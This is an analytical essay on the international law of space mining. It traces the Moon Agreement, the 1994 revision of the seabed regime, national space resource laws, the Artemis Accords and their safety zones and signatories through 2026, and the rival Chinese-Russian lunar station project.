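The seven parties argued that Article 11 was the only provision in the UN space treaties that foresaw mining. They called it "an intelligent approach" to let the states involved design the regime once mining became feasible. In their view, the Agreement did not rule out any form of mining, public or private, compatible with the common heritage principle.

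This did not answer the American objection of 1980, which was that nobody could know what the later negotiation would produce. The seven parties called this uncertainty flexibility and proposed no limit on what the regime could demand. *Relaunching the Moon Agreement*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, reports that the parties were also working on a joint declaration about mining. In a more recent submission to COPUOS, the International Institute of Space Law (IISL) wrote that states had "largely disregarded" the treaty and found this somewhat understandable given the number of parties.

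### Rewriting the seabed rules

Governments did repair the other treaty based on the common heritage principle, the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. Part XI of the convention covers the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. It created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there, and the Enterprise, through which the Authority would do its own mining.

The conference adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. On 9 July, President Reagan said in a statement that the states voting against or abstaining produced more than 60 percent of the world's gross national product (Reagan Library, 1982). He praised most of the text, including the rules on navigation and overflight, and listed objections only to the seabed part.

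The Convention needed ratification by any sixty states. According to O'Brien's *Beyond UNISPACE*, Guyana became the sixtieth in 1993, so the Convention would take effect in November 1994 with most industrial states still outside it. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks on Part XI since 1990. On 28 July 1994, less than four months before the Convention was due to take effect, governments approved the result, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994).

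Its terms match Reagan's list of objections closely.

| Reagan's objection in 1982 | Change in 1994 |
|---|---|
| The rules would deter mining | Limits on production no longer apply, and mining follows commercial principles and world trade rules |
| The United States would lack a fair say in decisions | The largest economy may claim a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council, and groups of states with a special stake can block decisions |
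| Amendments could bind the United States without its approval | The clauses on a review conference no longer apply, and the Authority's Assembly reviews the regime only if the Council recommends it |
| Companies would have to hand over technology | The clause no longer applies, and buyers seek technology on the open market |
| Future miners had no assured access | The Council must approve a plan that its expert commission recommends, unless two-thirds of members and a majority in every group vote against it |

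Member states also no longer had to finance the Enterprise, which would begin mining through joint ventures and have the same obligations as any other miner.

Another clause dealt with Ratiner's worry about investors waiting for rules that had not yet been written. If a state with a company ready to mine the seabed asks for mining rules, the Council has two years to adopt them. If it misses the deadline, it must still consider a pending application and provisionally approve it under existing rules and principles.

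The 1994 text still reaffirmed that the seabed was the common heritage of mankind, but governments had changed what the phrase required. Ratiner was therefore wrong to think its political meaning was fixed, although changing it took the end of the Cold War and twelve years of refusal by industrial states.

The drafters avoided a formal amendment. Governments were to read Part XI and the new agreement as a single instrument, and the new agreement would prevail wherever the two conflicted. Any state that joined the Convention from then on also accepted the new agreement. Existing parties that signed under a simplified procedure became bound after twelve months without ratifying again, unless they objected in writing.

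The agreement could enter into force only after forty states had consented to it, including at least seven from a group that had invested in exploring the seabed. Five of those seven had to be developed countries. Forty states had consented by September 1995, according to the list in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, but the agreement did not enter fully into force until 28 July 1996 because it lacked a fifth developed investor. Germany, Italy, France and Japan had already consented, and the Netherlands became the fifth on 28 June. Governments applied the agreement provisionally until it entered into force.

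China had joined three weeks before the Netherlands. Russia and the United Kingdom joined in 1997, and Canada in 2003. The UN list shows 153 parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* also lists Kyrgyzstan (2025) and Cambodia (2026).

### Why the United States still stayed out

The United States signed the 1994 agreement the day after its adoption and applied it provisionally. Provisional membership of the Authority could not last beyond 16 November 1998. The United States had not ratified by then, and it still has not.

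Supporters of ratification argue, as in UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*, that the new text met every one of Reagan's concerns, and that the United States would hold a permanent Council seat and could block most important decisions. They are partly right about blocking decisions. The United States could block rules on mining and on sharing its proceeds by itself, because these require consensus in the Council. That would include payments to national liberation movements, another of Reagan's objections. On ordinary questions of substance, it would need two of the other three members of its group to vote with it.

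The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, which opposes ratification, replies that Reagan's objections went beyond mining, citing his private diary and a statement he made in January 1982. The diary may support this claim. The January statement is weaker evidence, because the conditions cited from it, on amendments, technology and liberation movements, all concerned the seabed regime. Reagan also said then that the United States remained committed to negotiating a treaty.

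The votes in the Senate mattered more than what Reagan would have thought. In 2012, O'Brien writes, 34 senators signed a letter promising to vote against the Convention, exactly enough to defeat it. The concessions of 1994 had answered most of the objections of 1982 and brought in nearly every industrial state, but just over a third of the Senate could still block ratification.

### An implementation agreement for the Moon

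The seabed precedent suggested a way to repair the Moon Agreement without changing its text, by adding a second agreement to settle what Article 11 left open. The most persistent advocate of this approach has been Dennis O'Brien of the Space Treaty Project, an American advocacy group. In *Closing the Gap in Space Law*, O'Brien (2020) describes the problem as the lack of an internationally recognized procedure for granting property rights at a location in space.

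O'Brien's draft had ten paragraphs, under which governments would recognize private rights and companies would accept public obligations in return. It postponed the dispute over sharing money and relied on existing institutions where possible. In slides from 2022, he presented a model agreement that states could adopt with or without the Moon Agreement, and which again left fees for later.

The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, which brought together governments, companies and academics, proposed similar terms in the "building blocks" for an international framework that it finished in 2019. *Relevant considerations for developing a set of initial recommended principles* (2023), a COPUOS paper by Australia, Austria and the Netherlands, quotes them at length. The framework would regulate mining step by step and respect Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. It would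 encourage companies to share benefits, for example through training or joint ventures, but would not require payments.

Drafts with market-friendly terms existed, but no group of governments negotiated one into a treaty. Nobody has documented why, though differences between the Moon Agreement and the Law of the Sea Convention probably explain it. Industrial states wanted the rest of the Convention, especially its navigation rules, so they had a reason to fix the part they disliked. The Moon Agreement contained little else that a launch state needed. American officials had said in 1980 that the United States would do most of what the agreement required even without a treaty.

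The seabed case also differed in money and timing. Some investors had already spent tens of millions of dollars on exploration, and the Convention was about to take effect. The Moon Agreement had been in force since 1984 without inconveniencing states that stayed out. Three of its defenders, Australia, Austria and the Netherlands, argued in their 2023 paper that only the parties should establish the mining regime. That condition was unattractive to launch states, which would have to accept Article 11 before they could vote on what it meant.

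By 2020 the American position had hardened. In April President Trump signed an executive order stating that the United States did not view space as a global commons and instructing the Secretary of State to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law.

### Four national laws

Governments that wanted space mining had by then begun to pass their own laws for it. The United States went first, with the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which President Obama signed on 25 November 2015. The act entitles American citizens engaged in commercial recovery of space resources to any they obtain, with the right "to possess, own, transport, use, and sell" them. Under the act, citizens include companies organized under American law, and a space resource is any non-living resource in place in outer space, including water and minerals.

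The right begins when the citizen obtains the material, so finding a deposit gives no claim to it. The citizen must also exercise the right in line with the international obligations of the United States. Congress added that it was not asserting sovereignty over, or ownership of, any celestial body.

Luxembourg followed with a law of 20 July 2017. Its first article provides that space resources can be owned. A company needs government authorization for each mission and must have its registered office in Luxembourg, but its shareholders can come from anywhere. Luxembourg cannot launch anything itself, and the law offered foreign investors a country in which to base their space resource companies.

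The United Arab Emirates' space law of 2019 is less direct. It leaves the cabinet to set conditions for permits to explore and use space resources, including buying, selling, transporting and storing them. It treats ownership as possible without declaring it. Under Japan's more precise act of June 2021, a company with a permit and an approved plan owns the material it extracts under the plan once it takes possession of it intending to own it.

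### Does owning the ore mean owning the ground?

Critics argue that these laws breach the ban on national appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. They say a company owns lunar ice only if some government's courts will protect its title, so a government that promises that protection is exercising authority over part of the Moon. They also argue that the United States owns nothing on the Moon and so cannot give companies rights it does not have.

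In a 2019 working paper for the United Nations Legal Subcommittee, delegates argued that the purpose of national space law under Article VI is to make a state's companies comply with the treaty. They concluded that national law cannot decide what the treaty permits and that the rules on mining have to be international.

Defenders answer that Article II is about territory. No state may own the high seas, yet a crew owns the fish it catches there, under the law of its own country. On this view, the national laws recognize a title that the miner acquires by taking possession, rather than granting something that belongs to the state. The Japanese act is worded this way. Defenders also note that the United States has always treated the Apollo rocks as its property, and that in 1993 a private buyer at a New York auction paid $442,500 for a few grains of Soviet lunar soil.

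Neither comparison is perfect. Fish reproduce, and states manage many stocks by treaty, whereas ice dug out of a lunar crater does not come back. The lunar samples were small, and states had collected them for science. But even the seven parties that defended the Moon Agreement in their 2008 statement accepted that international law did not prohibit exploiting space resources, so long as miners respected Article II.

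The defenders have the better argument about ore, but their case is weaker for the mine itself. Useful ice may lie in a few small areas, and a company that kept its machines on one of them for thirty years could exclude everyone else without claiming to own it. That would come close to appropriation "by means of use or occupation", which Article II prohibits. None of the four laws gives a company title to a deposit it has not yet dug out, so the laws themselves do not breach Article II in this way.

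The same restraint limits their value to investors, because it does not resolve Schmitt's complaint about a competitor next door. An American company now has title to what it extracts, at least in American courts, but the Act of 2015 cannot keep a Chinese or Russian company off the rest of the deposit.

The laws are also weak evidence of what the treaty means. An interpretation carries legal weight when the parties to a treaty agree on it, in words or through consistent practice, but four governments are a small fraction of this treaty's 118 parties. The United States needed other governments to endorse its reading of Article II, and in 2020 it wrote that reading into Section 10 of the Artemis Accords.

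## 2020 to 2026: what the Artemis Accords say and how they gained signatories

President Trump signed Executive Order 13914, *Encouraging International Support for the Recovery and Use of Space Resources*, on 6 April 2020, six months before the first governments signed the Artemis Accords. In it, he argued that doubt about the right to mine had discouraged some companies from joining the American return to the Moon, and that the Moon Agreement had deepened the doubt. He noted that only 18 countries had ratified the agreement, including 17 of the 95 members of COPUOS.

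In Section 2 of the order, Trump stated that the United States did not regard the treaty as "an effective or necessary instrument" for guiding states on commercial work on the Moon and other bodies. He also instructed the Secretary of State to object to treating it as customary law, which matters legally because a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming is generally not bound by that custom.

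The Office of Space Commerce's *President Signs Executive Order on Space Resource Utilization*, an announcement published the same day as the order, describes the Moon Agreement as "a failed attempt at constraining free enterprise" in a list of highlights. Some accounts wrongly attribute those words to the order itself, whose criticism is narrower and concerns legal uncertainty and low membership. The phrase is also doubtful as history, since the treaty let private companies work on the Moon under their governments' supervision.

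The order also required the State Department to seek joint statements and "bilateral and multilateral arrangements" with other countries on space mining, and to report to the President within 180 days, by 3 October.

### From May to October 2020

NASA announced the principles of the Accords in May 2020. ExecutiveGov's *NASA Creates Int'l Agreements for Artemis Mission Participation* described the Accords at the time as a bilateral agreement for countries that wanted to join Artemis, the American program to return people to the Moon. They would cover all lunar exploration except work on the Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, which was to have its own intergovernmental agreement.

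NASA and the State Department then discussed the wording separately with each possible partner government, according to *Eight Countries Sign Artemis Accords*. NASA did not publish its first draft, so outsiders cannot tell how much the partners changed. Mike Gold, the NASA official responsible for international relations, told reporters that their comments had improved the text substantially. As an example, SpaceNews reported, he said that NASA had been thinking of the Moon and later Mars, but Japan, which had sent robotic spacecraft to asteroids, wanted the accords to cover asteroids and comets too.

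Eight governments signed the Accords on 13 October 2020: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia, Italy, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates. They included all three governments that already had space mining laws, as well as Japan, which passed one in June 2021.

NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, said he had not gone to an international body because assembling all the nations of the world first would take "a very, very long time" and NASA had a mandate to go quickly. Critics replied that the United States was bypassing the United Nations. Bridenstine had a point about speed, at least. COPUOS took nine years to get from Argentina's 1970 draft to the text of the Moon Agreement, while the Accords took five months from announcement to signing ceremony.

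### What the signatories promise

*The Artemis Accords* (NASA, 2020) has thirteen sections. In the preamble, the signatories affirm the importance of complying with the Outer Space Treaty and the UN agreements on rescue, liability and registration. The preamble omits only one of the five UN space treaties, the Moon Agreement.

Section 1 limits the principles to civil activities that the signatories' civil space agencies carry out on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, in orbit around the Moon or Mars, at the Lagrangian points of the Earth-Moon system (where a spacecraft can hold its position with little fuel), and in transit between these places. Earth orbit is not on the list, so the Accords would not cover a data center there even if a space agency ran it.

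The Accords also don't cover military missions or, as *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026) points out, companies working on their own account. Each signatory commits to taking "appropriate steps" to make those acting on its behalf comply, so the principles apply to a contractor only through its contract. A company mining ice for NASA would have to follow the Accords, but it could sell ice to a private customer without following them.

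Several of the sections are short and cover ordinary matters of cooperation.

- Section 4, transparency: signatories share information about their space policies and exploration plans, in line with their national rules.
- Section 5, interoperability: they make reasonable efforts to use common standards for such things as fuel, power, landing and communications systems.
- Section 6, emergencies: they make all reasonable efforts to help people in distress in space.
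- Section 7, registration: when they work together, they decide which of them will register each space object. If a country outside the Registration Convention is involved, they consult it about what to do.
- Section 8, data: they share scientific data openly and in a timely way. Companies are exempt unless they are working for a signatory, and governments may protect commercial secrets and information under export control.
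- Section 9, heritage: they intend to preserve historic landing sites, spacecraft and other traces of activity on celestial bodies.
- Section 12, debris: they plan for the safe disposal of spacecraft and limit new long-lived debris as far as practicable.

The Accords' short section on registration is important because, under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction over the space objects it registers. NASA said in its press release on the ceremony that any nation taking part in Artemis had to have signed the Registration Convention or do so "with alacrity", but the Accords contain no such requirement.

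Much of this restates existing law. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy (2023), in *The Artemis Accords*, an introductory note for an American collection of legal documents, report that scholars sort the principles into three groups. Most, including those on rescue, registration and debris, reflect norms that states had already accepted. The sections on interoperability, mining and safety zones are presented only as refinements of existing rules. The principle on protecting heritage is essentially new. Protecting the Apollo sites means keeping others away from them, and the White House science office recognized in 2018 that other countries might see this as a pretext for securing indefinite rights over lunar territory.

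### Section 10 and the meaning of Article II

The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", which Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Because of the word "inherently", a signatory could still argue, without contradicting the Accords, that a mine which shut everyone else out for decades breached Article II.

The American position behind the sentence has not changed since the Moon Agreement talks of 1973. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy quote a March 2023 submission to COPUOS's Legal Subcommittee in which the United States again distinguished resources in place from resources that someone has removed.

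Signatories also commit to informing the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their resource extraction. The Accords do not settle any of the questions that the Moon Agreement left to a future international regime, or promise a conference on them. The signatories only "intend to use their experience" to contribute to international rules, including through COPUOS. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy think that even if a binding regime was premature, the text could have included an assurance that mining would serve the interests of all countries.

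The Accords' 78 signatories give the American reading of Article II much wider support than the four national laws did. They number about two-thirds as many as the Outer Space Treaty's 118 parties, although a signatory need not be a party to the treaty. The main obstacle to treating the Accords as an agreement on what the treaty means is that all its parties have to agree, and Russia and China have not signed. The Accords' political form matters less, because such an agreement need not be a treaty itself. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy also conclude that the Accords as a whole do not reflect customary law, because some of the states most affected reject parts of them.

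### Safety zones

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to conduct their activities with due regard for the interests of others, and lets a state ask for consultations if it expects harmful interference. Section 11 of the Accords is an attempt to turn these rules into a procedure. Dust blown up by a lander's exhaust could damage a nearby drilling rig, so the rig's operator needs a way to warn other missions.

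Under the Accords, a signatory works out the area in which its operation, or an accident, could reasonably cause harmful interference. It announces this safety zone to the other signatories and to the UN Secretary-General, and explains the basis for the zone if another signatory asks. It changes the zone when the operation changes and ends it when the operation stops. Other signatories commit to giving notice and coordinating before they operate inside the zone, as long as the zone is reasonable.

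A safety zone entitles its operator to notice and coordination but gives no right to refuse entry, because the signatories also commit to respecting free access to all areas of celestial bodies. The Accords set no maximum size or time limit for a zone, only the standards of reasonableness and accepted engineering principles.

Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy compare the zones with those around offshore installations, which the law of the sea allows to extend up to 500 meters into waters that ships can otherwise cross freely. They also trace the idea to the "building blocks" of the Hague working group. They worry that a zone of uncertain size, lasting as long as the operation does, could come close to the appropriation by use that Article II forbids.

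Safety zones give a mining company modest protection. They do not resolve Senator Schmitt's worry about a competitor next door, because a zone depends on where interference could occur, and a rival drilling carefully at the far end of the same deposit might not interfere with anything. Only signatories have promised to respect the zones, so a Chinese or Russian mission would owe an American one no more than the due regard that Article IX already requires.

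### One text, many separate agreements

The Accords are a single text and not a treaty, though people often describe them as a set of bilateral treaties between the United States and its partners. Under Section 13, a state that wants to join sends its signature to the US government "for addition to this text". The Government of Lithuania, which signed in May 2024, published a copy with the same wording as the 2020 original.

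The mistake is understandable, because NASA presented the Accords in May 2020 as bilateral agreements and negotiated with each government separately. In October, SpaceNews reported that NASA was "implementing" the Accords as a series of bilateral agreements, which is correct if it refers to later agreements. Even the British government mislabels the text, listing it under "International treaty" on its web page *The Artemis Accords* (2020).

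The text of the Artemis Accords shows that they are not a binding treaty. Section 1 describes them as a "political commitment". Under Section 13, they are "not eligible for registration" with the United Nations, which Article 102 of the UN Charter requires for governments' treaties. The United States sends the Secretary-General a copy for circulation only. The text has no entry-into-force condition, no rules on amendment or withdrawal and no way to settle disputes. The only continuing duty under Section 13 is to consult periodically.

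Legally binding duties arise in other documents. Under Section 2, governments and agencies that want to work together conclude memoranda of understanding, implementing arrangements or similar instruments. These should refer to the Accords and cover matters such as liability, intellectual property and transfers of goods and technical data. On the day Italy signed, Giorgio Saccoccia, the president of the Italian Space Agency, said that his government had adhered to a set of principles and that the agencies were now ready to implement the agreements the program needed.

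Australia, Italy and Japan had already signed agreements with NASA on cooperation in Artemis before the ceremony. A partner that broke the Accords would violate no treaty, but it could lose work it cared about. Bridenstine said that Artemis would be "a forcing function" for compliance with the Outer Space Treaty. Gold said, in remarks reported by The Space Review, that the treaty gave states little incentive to comply and that NASA would not let a country that did not take it seriously be part of the Accords. Excluding a country would be hard in practice because Section 13 allows any state to sign and has no procedure for expelling one, so NASA's real leverage is its choice of mission partners.

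This form also meant that the American government did not need the two-thirds Senate vote that had been an obstacle to the Moon Agreement and the Law of the Sea Convention. It needed only the signature of the head of NASA. The chief executive of the UK's space agency signed for the United Kingdom.

### From eight signatories to seventy-eight

Governments joined slowly at first. The pace picked up in 2024, dropped in 2025 and recovered in 2026.

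| Year | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (from 13 October) | 9 | 9 |
| 2021 | 5 | 14 |
| 2022 | 9 | 23 |
| 2023 | 10 | 33 |
| 2024 | 19 | 52 |
| 2025 | 7 | 59 |
| 2026 (to 28 October) | 19 | 78 |

Vietnam became the 78th signatory on 28 October 2026, at a ceremony in Quang Ninh province (VietnamPlus, *US welcomes Vietnam's accession to Artemis Accords on space exploration*, 2026).

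Several signatories have rockets of their own. Japan signed at the start, Israel and France in 2022, and India in June 2023, two months before it landed a spacecraft on the Moon. Five countries have made soft landings there, and three of them (the United States, India and Japan) are signatories.

Access to the Artemis program best explains the early signatures. Canada had announced plans to contribute to the Gateway before it signed, and Australia, Italy and Japan already had agreements with NASA. *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* quotes Gold on the larger contributions, which include an airlock from the United Arab Emirates and rovers from Japan. Governments like these already wanted to do the work that came with the Accords.

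The evidence is weaker for countries with small space programs. Gold's example of a modest contribution was graduate students analyzing lunar terrain. NASA says it received four CubeSats, small satellites built to a standard size, after a call to signatories. Four satellites cannot explain why most of the dozens of signatories joined. Uzbekistan, the 77th signatory, hopes to launch its first CubeSat by 2028.

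Still, the prospect of access may matter more to governments than access itself. Peru's vice foreign minister, Felix Denegri, said his country had joined to take part in a dialogue on trends in space exploration and to form ties that would help its scientific and aerospace development. Paraguayan remarks in a NASA release similarly mentioned the country's standing among space nations and new research opportunities. In March 2026 NASA held an event on its plans for a Moon base, and it has since offered signatories more ways to take part. Seventeen of the year's nineteen signatures came after that event. The timing is consistent with governments responding to the offer, but American diplomats were also seeking signatures in those months, and the dates alone cannot show how much each contributed.

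Signing the Accords requires little, which helps to explain why so many countries have done so. A signatory does not have to ratify anything, pay anything or contribute to Artemis, and a country with no missions beyond Earth orbit has almost nothing to change. Signing also does not rule out working with the rival International Lunar Research Station (ILRS), the Moon base project led by China with Russia. Thailand, Senegal and Serbia have joined both.

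The light burden of signing cannot fully explain why states joined the Accords, though. Joining the Moon Agreement would also have placed little burden on a country without rockets, apart from the work of ratification, and only eighteen states ever did so. Unlike the Moon Agreement, the Accords had the backing of a powerful government that wanted other states to sign and could offer them something in return.

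Plenty of evidence suggests that Washington used the Accords in its diplomacy. India signed during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's state visit to the United States, and Nigeria and Rwanda signed at a summit of American and African leaders. Malaysia and the Philippines signed on the sidelines of the 2025 summits of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The signing in Samarkand happened while Secretary of State Marco Rubio was visiting Uzbekistan, according to NASA (2026). Foreign ministers or ambassadors, who are not usually responsible for space programs, signed for about a quarter of the 78 states.

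The State Department and NASA both presented Vietnam's signature as an extension of its strategic partnership with the United States, which covers defense, trade and law enforcement. Those are American descriptions, and Vietnam may have had other reasons. Governments also use summits to sign documents they have already decided to sign, so a signing at a summit is weak evidence of motive. But it is unlikely that so many governments independently reached a decision on space policy just in time for an official visit.

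These explanations probably apply to different countries. Governments with hardware to contribute signed for access, and many of the later ones signed mainly to improve relations with the United States. Signing was easy for both groups because it required little of them.

### Workshops and tabletop exercises

The signatories now consult regularly, as they promised to. They first met in September 2022 and have held a workshop every year since 2023. Since at least the second workshop, in 2024, officials have discussed a few of the principles in detail, tested them against hypothetical missions and reported to meetings of agency heads. NASA lists the main subjects as non-interference, debris, interoperability and the release of scientific data. Non-interference includes telling each other expected launch dates, landing locations and the general nature of planned activities.

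The fourth workshop took place in Lima on 13 and 14 May 2026. According to NASA (2026), representatives of 30 countries reviewed their governments' planned lunar landing and orbiting missions and did a tabletop exercise on operating in a crowded and difficult lunar environment. Participants expected more than a dozen landings over the next eighteen months.

The Accords have so far produced exchanges of information and shared habits. NASA has released more about its own lunar missions, and in 2025 it promised to host a workshop on transparency and data sharing. Its account of the Lima meeting includes no agreed rule, such as a standard size for a safety zone or a minimum period of notice before a landing. Fewer than half of the 67 signatories at the time attended, which fits the view that many governments signed for reasons other than running lunar missions.

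For the countries that do plan landings, the exchanges may be useful even without formal rules, because two missions can avoid each other only if each knows where the other is going. But the states most likely to surprise an American mission on the Moon do not take part in them.

### States in both groups

Twelve of the Moon Agreement's seventeen parties have signed the Accords. The table compares the UN depositary's list of parties with the Accords' signatories up to 28 October 2026.

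| Party to the Moon Agreement | Joined the Moon Agreement | Signed the Accords |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1986 | 13 October 2020 |
| Mexico | 1991 | 9 December 2021 |
| Netherlands | 1983 | 1 November 2023 |
| Belgium | 2004 | 23 January 2024 |
| Uruguay | 1981 | 15 February 2024 |
| Peru | 2005 | 30 May 2024 |
| Armenia | 2018 | 12 June 2024 |
| Chile | 1981 | 25 October 2024 |
| Austria | 1984 | 11 December 2024 |
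| Philippines | 1981 | 27 October 2025 |
| Morocco | 1993 | 29 April 2026 |
| Turkey | 2012 | 31 August 2026 |
| Pakistan | 1986 | No |
| Kazakhstan | 2001 | No |
| Lebanon | 2006 | No |
| Kuwait | 2014 | No |
| Venezuela | 2016 | No |

Turkey signed most recently, and NASA (2026) counts it as the 71st signatory. The twelve Moon Agreement parties that have signed the Accords include all five states whose ratifications brought the agreement into force in 1984. They also include six of the seven states that published the 2008 joint statement in its favor; the seventh, Pakistan, has not signed.

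Whether a state can honor both the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords depends on the old dispute over whether Article 11 of the Agreement implies a moratorium on mining. On Ratiner's reading, a party to the Agreement would breach it by supporting mining under the Accords before an international regime existed, but on Owen's reading, Section 10 of the Accords is compatible with the Agreement. Australia sees no conflict, according to Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy.

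The Moon Agreement would prevail in a conflict with the Accords, because it is binding and they are not. Section 2 of the Accords also says that cooperative activities should follow each signatory's legal obligations. An Australian agency that extracted lunar ice with NASA would therefore still have to comply with "equitable sharing" under the Moon Agreement, while NASA would not. Nobody has had to work out what that means in practice, so the twelve states that support both texts have not had to choose between them.

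Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in July 2012 and signed the Accords on 14 July 2022. On 5 January 2023 it notified the UN Secretary-General that it was withdrawing from the Moon Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect on 5 January 2024. It is the only state to have left the Agreement.

Saudi Arabia gave notice less than six months after signing the Accords, which suggests a connection. But the Accords did not require it to leave the Moon Agreement, and Australia and Mexico had already signed without leaving. The ten parties to the Agreement that signed the Accords later have not left either.

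## 2021 to 2026: China, Russia and the talks at the United Nations

Critics of the Artemis Accords object to the way the United States produced them and to their provisions on mining and safety zones. China and Russia share some of these objections. Neither has signed the Accords, but their positions differ more than that suggests.

### The case against the Accords

Four days before the first signing ceremony, *Science* published *U.S. Policy Puts the Safe Development of Space at Risk*, a Policy Forum article by Aaron Boley and Michael Byers (2020), two professors at the University of British Columbia. They argued that Washington was using its own laws and agreements with individual partners to win acceptance for its reading of the Outer Space Treaty. If enough governments accepted that reading, it would prevail, and the United States would control access to the Moon and the asteroids because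 it licenses most of the world's space companies. Boley and Byers wanted governments to negotiate a UN treaty on space mining instead.

On 26 October 2020, less than two weeks after the ceremony, the Russian diplomat Gloria Agaronova told a committee of the General Assembly that the principles of the 1967 treaty fully apply to the resources of the Moon and other celestial bodies, according to TASS's *Russia believes that 1967 Outer Space Treaty applicable to Moon's resources*. This position can support the stricter reading of Article II, under which the ban on appropriation still covers ore after a miner has dug it out.

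Russia's delegate went further in April 2026 at the Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS. According to the United Nations' *Outer Space*, a machine-made transcript, the delegate called space resources an integral part of outer space. Russia was particularly concerned about attempts to legalize the appropriation of extracted minerals through national law, and to create a special legal regime for parts of celestial bodies through "security zones". The delegate expected such unilateral interpretations to fragment space law and make it difficult or even impossible to agree on international rules later.

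The delegate did not name the Accords or any country, but the complaint fits the national mining laws and the Accords' safety zones. Russian has a single word for "safety" and "security", so the interpreter may have chosen the harsher term. It is less clear whether Russia thinks extraction itself is unlawful. The Soviet Union brought back lunar soil and treated it as its own. Russia also asked for agreed definitions as a first step toward international rules on resources, which would make little sense if all mining were illegal. More plausibly, Russia opposes letting individual states decide the matter.

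China's own statements are milder. At the same meeting, its delegate welcomed the UN talks on space resources and did not criticize any other state's laws. China did endorse a statement in which the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, expressed concern that some countries had passed laws allowing the exploitation of celestial bodies for economic purposes. India read the statement for the group, although India had signed the Accords in 2023.

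According to SpaceNews, China had already signaled in a March 2024 submission to the UN that it considered the use of space resources, including mining, lawful as long as states followed the Outer Space Treaty. It also asked the UN to consider states' major deep-space projects when deciding which resources to discuss, a request that suits China's own plans for a Moon base.

Some states that have signed the Accords are also uneasy about safety zones. In April 2026, Chile's delegate accepted that such zones might be technically justified, but feared that operators could use them to exclude others in practice, and suggested that they be temporary and non-exclusive. Argentina wanted provisions to keep safety measures from amounting to de facto appropriation. Colombia wanted to reduce the risk that mining would lead to de facto appropriation by those with the greatest capacity.

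### What the Accords' defenders reply

Defenders answer, accurately, that the Accords mostly restate the Outer Space Treaty and that signatories promised to support work on the subject at the United Nations. Austria's delegate described the Accords as a complement to the space treaties and said that Austria would act under them in full compliance with its international obligations, which include the Moon Agreement. Canada's delegate answered the charge of unilateralism by arguing that a state whose companies plan to mine needs some national rules to supervise them, as Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires.

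The first point is weaker than it seems, because restating a treaty is not neutral when governments disagree about its meaning. Section 10 of the Accords, on extraction, adopts one side's reading of Article II, which has been disputed since the 1970s.

American support for UN work also has limits. In another United Nations transcript from the April session, the American delegate said that the current legal framework was effective and that no further legally binding agreements on space were needed. The United States was willing to discuss non-binding principles at a high level, with the Accords as a starting point. It is therefore not offering the treaty that Boley and Byers called for.

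Their remedy also has a weakness. The United States could block a mining treaty in COPUOS, which had grown to 110 members by April 2026, as easily as it could decline to ratify one. A treaty that reached the General Assembly despite American reluctance would probably have the same fate as the Moon Agreement.

### The International Lunar Research Station

China and Russia agreed to build the International Lunar Research Station (ILRS) in a memorandum of understanding on 9 March 2021, less than five months after the first governments signed the Accords. They presented a roadmap in St. Petersburg that June and invited all interested countries to take part. The plan begins with robotic missions to survey the Moon and test landing technology. Five larger missions between 2031 and 2035 are to build the station, and crews would follow later. Several of the rockets and landers are still in development,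 and the first Russian lander on the project's list, Luna 25, crashed on the Moon in August 2023.

The project has thirteen member states.

| Member | Joined |
|---|---|
| China and Russia | 2021 |
| Venezuela, South Africa, Azerbaijan, Pakistan, Belarus, Egypt | 2023 |
| Thailand, Nicaragua, Serbia, Kazakhstan, Senegal | 2024 |

The ILRS is a construction project, whereas the Accords are a set of principles, so comparing its thirteen members with the Accords' 78 signatories can mislead. China and Russia cooperate under an agreement between their governments, which Russia ratified by law in June 2024. Other members joined through separate documents, often between space agencies. South Africa's, for example, is a memorandum of understanding that the head of its space agency signed with the Chinese ambassador. Universities and companies have also signed up. The members have no common text on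 who may own extracted resources or how far apart missions should stay, and neither China nor Russia has a national law on the subject.

Like NASA, China can reward partners in its project with a place on its missions. Pakistan sent a small orbiter to the Moon with China's Chang'e 6 mission in May 2024, and China plans to carry a Pakistani rover on Chang'e 8 in 2028. Venezuela, another member, gives the project access to its ground stations.

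China and Russia also courted European governments. In September 2021 they consulted experts from Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands, among others, on a draft declaration. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended that effort. All four countries have now signed the Accords, although Italy did so before the talks.

Thailand, Senegal and Serbia are the only countries in both groups. All three joined the ILRS in 2024 and signed the Accords later: Thailand in December 2024, Senegal in July 2025 and Serbia in 2026. Turkey applied to join the ILRS in April 2024 but had not been admitted when it signed the Accords in August 2026. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have required countries to stay out of the other's group.

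Belonging to both groups creates few legal problems, because the Accords apply to a signatory's own civil space activities. If a Thai agency ran an experiment at the ILRS, Thailand would have promised to release its scientific data and to coordinate before entering an American safety zone, but China would have made no such promise about the lander that carried the experiment. These three countries could pass information between the two groups, but none of them can commit China or Russia to anything.

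### Could China have joined the Accords?

Congress first passed the Wolf Amendment in 2011 and has kept it in annual spending laws. Named after Frank Wolf, the Virginia congressman who wrote it, the amendment bars NASA from using its funds to take part in or coordinate any bilateral activity with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically allows it.

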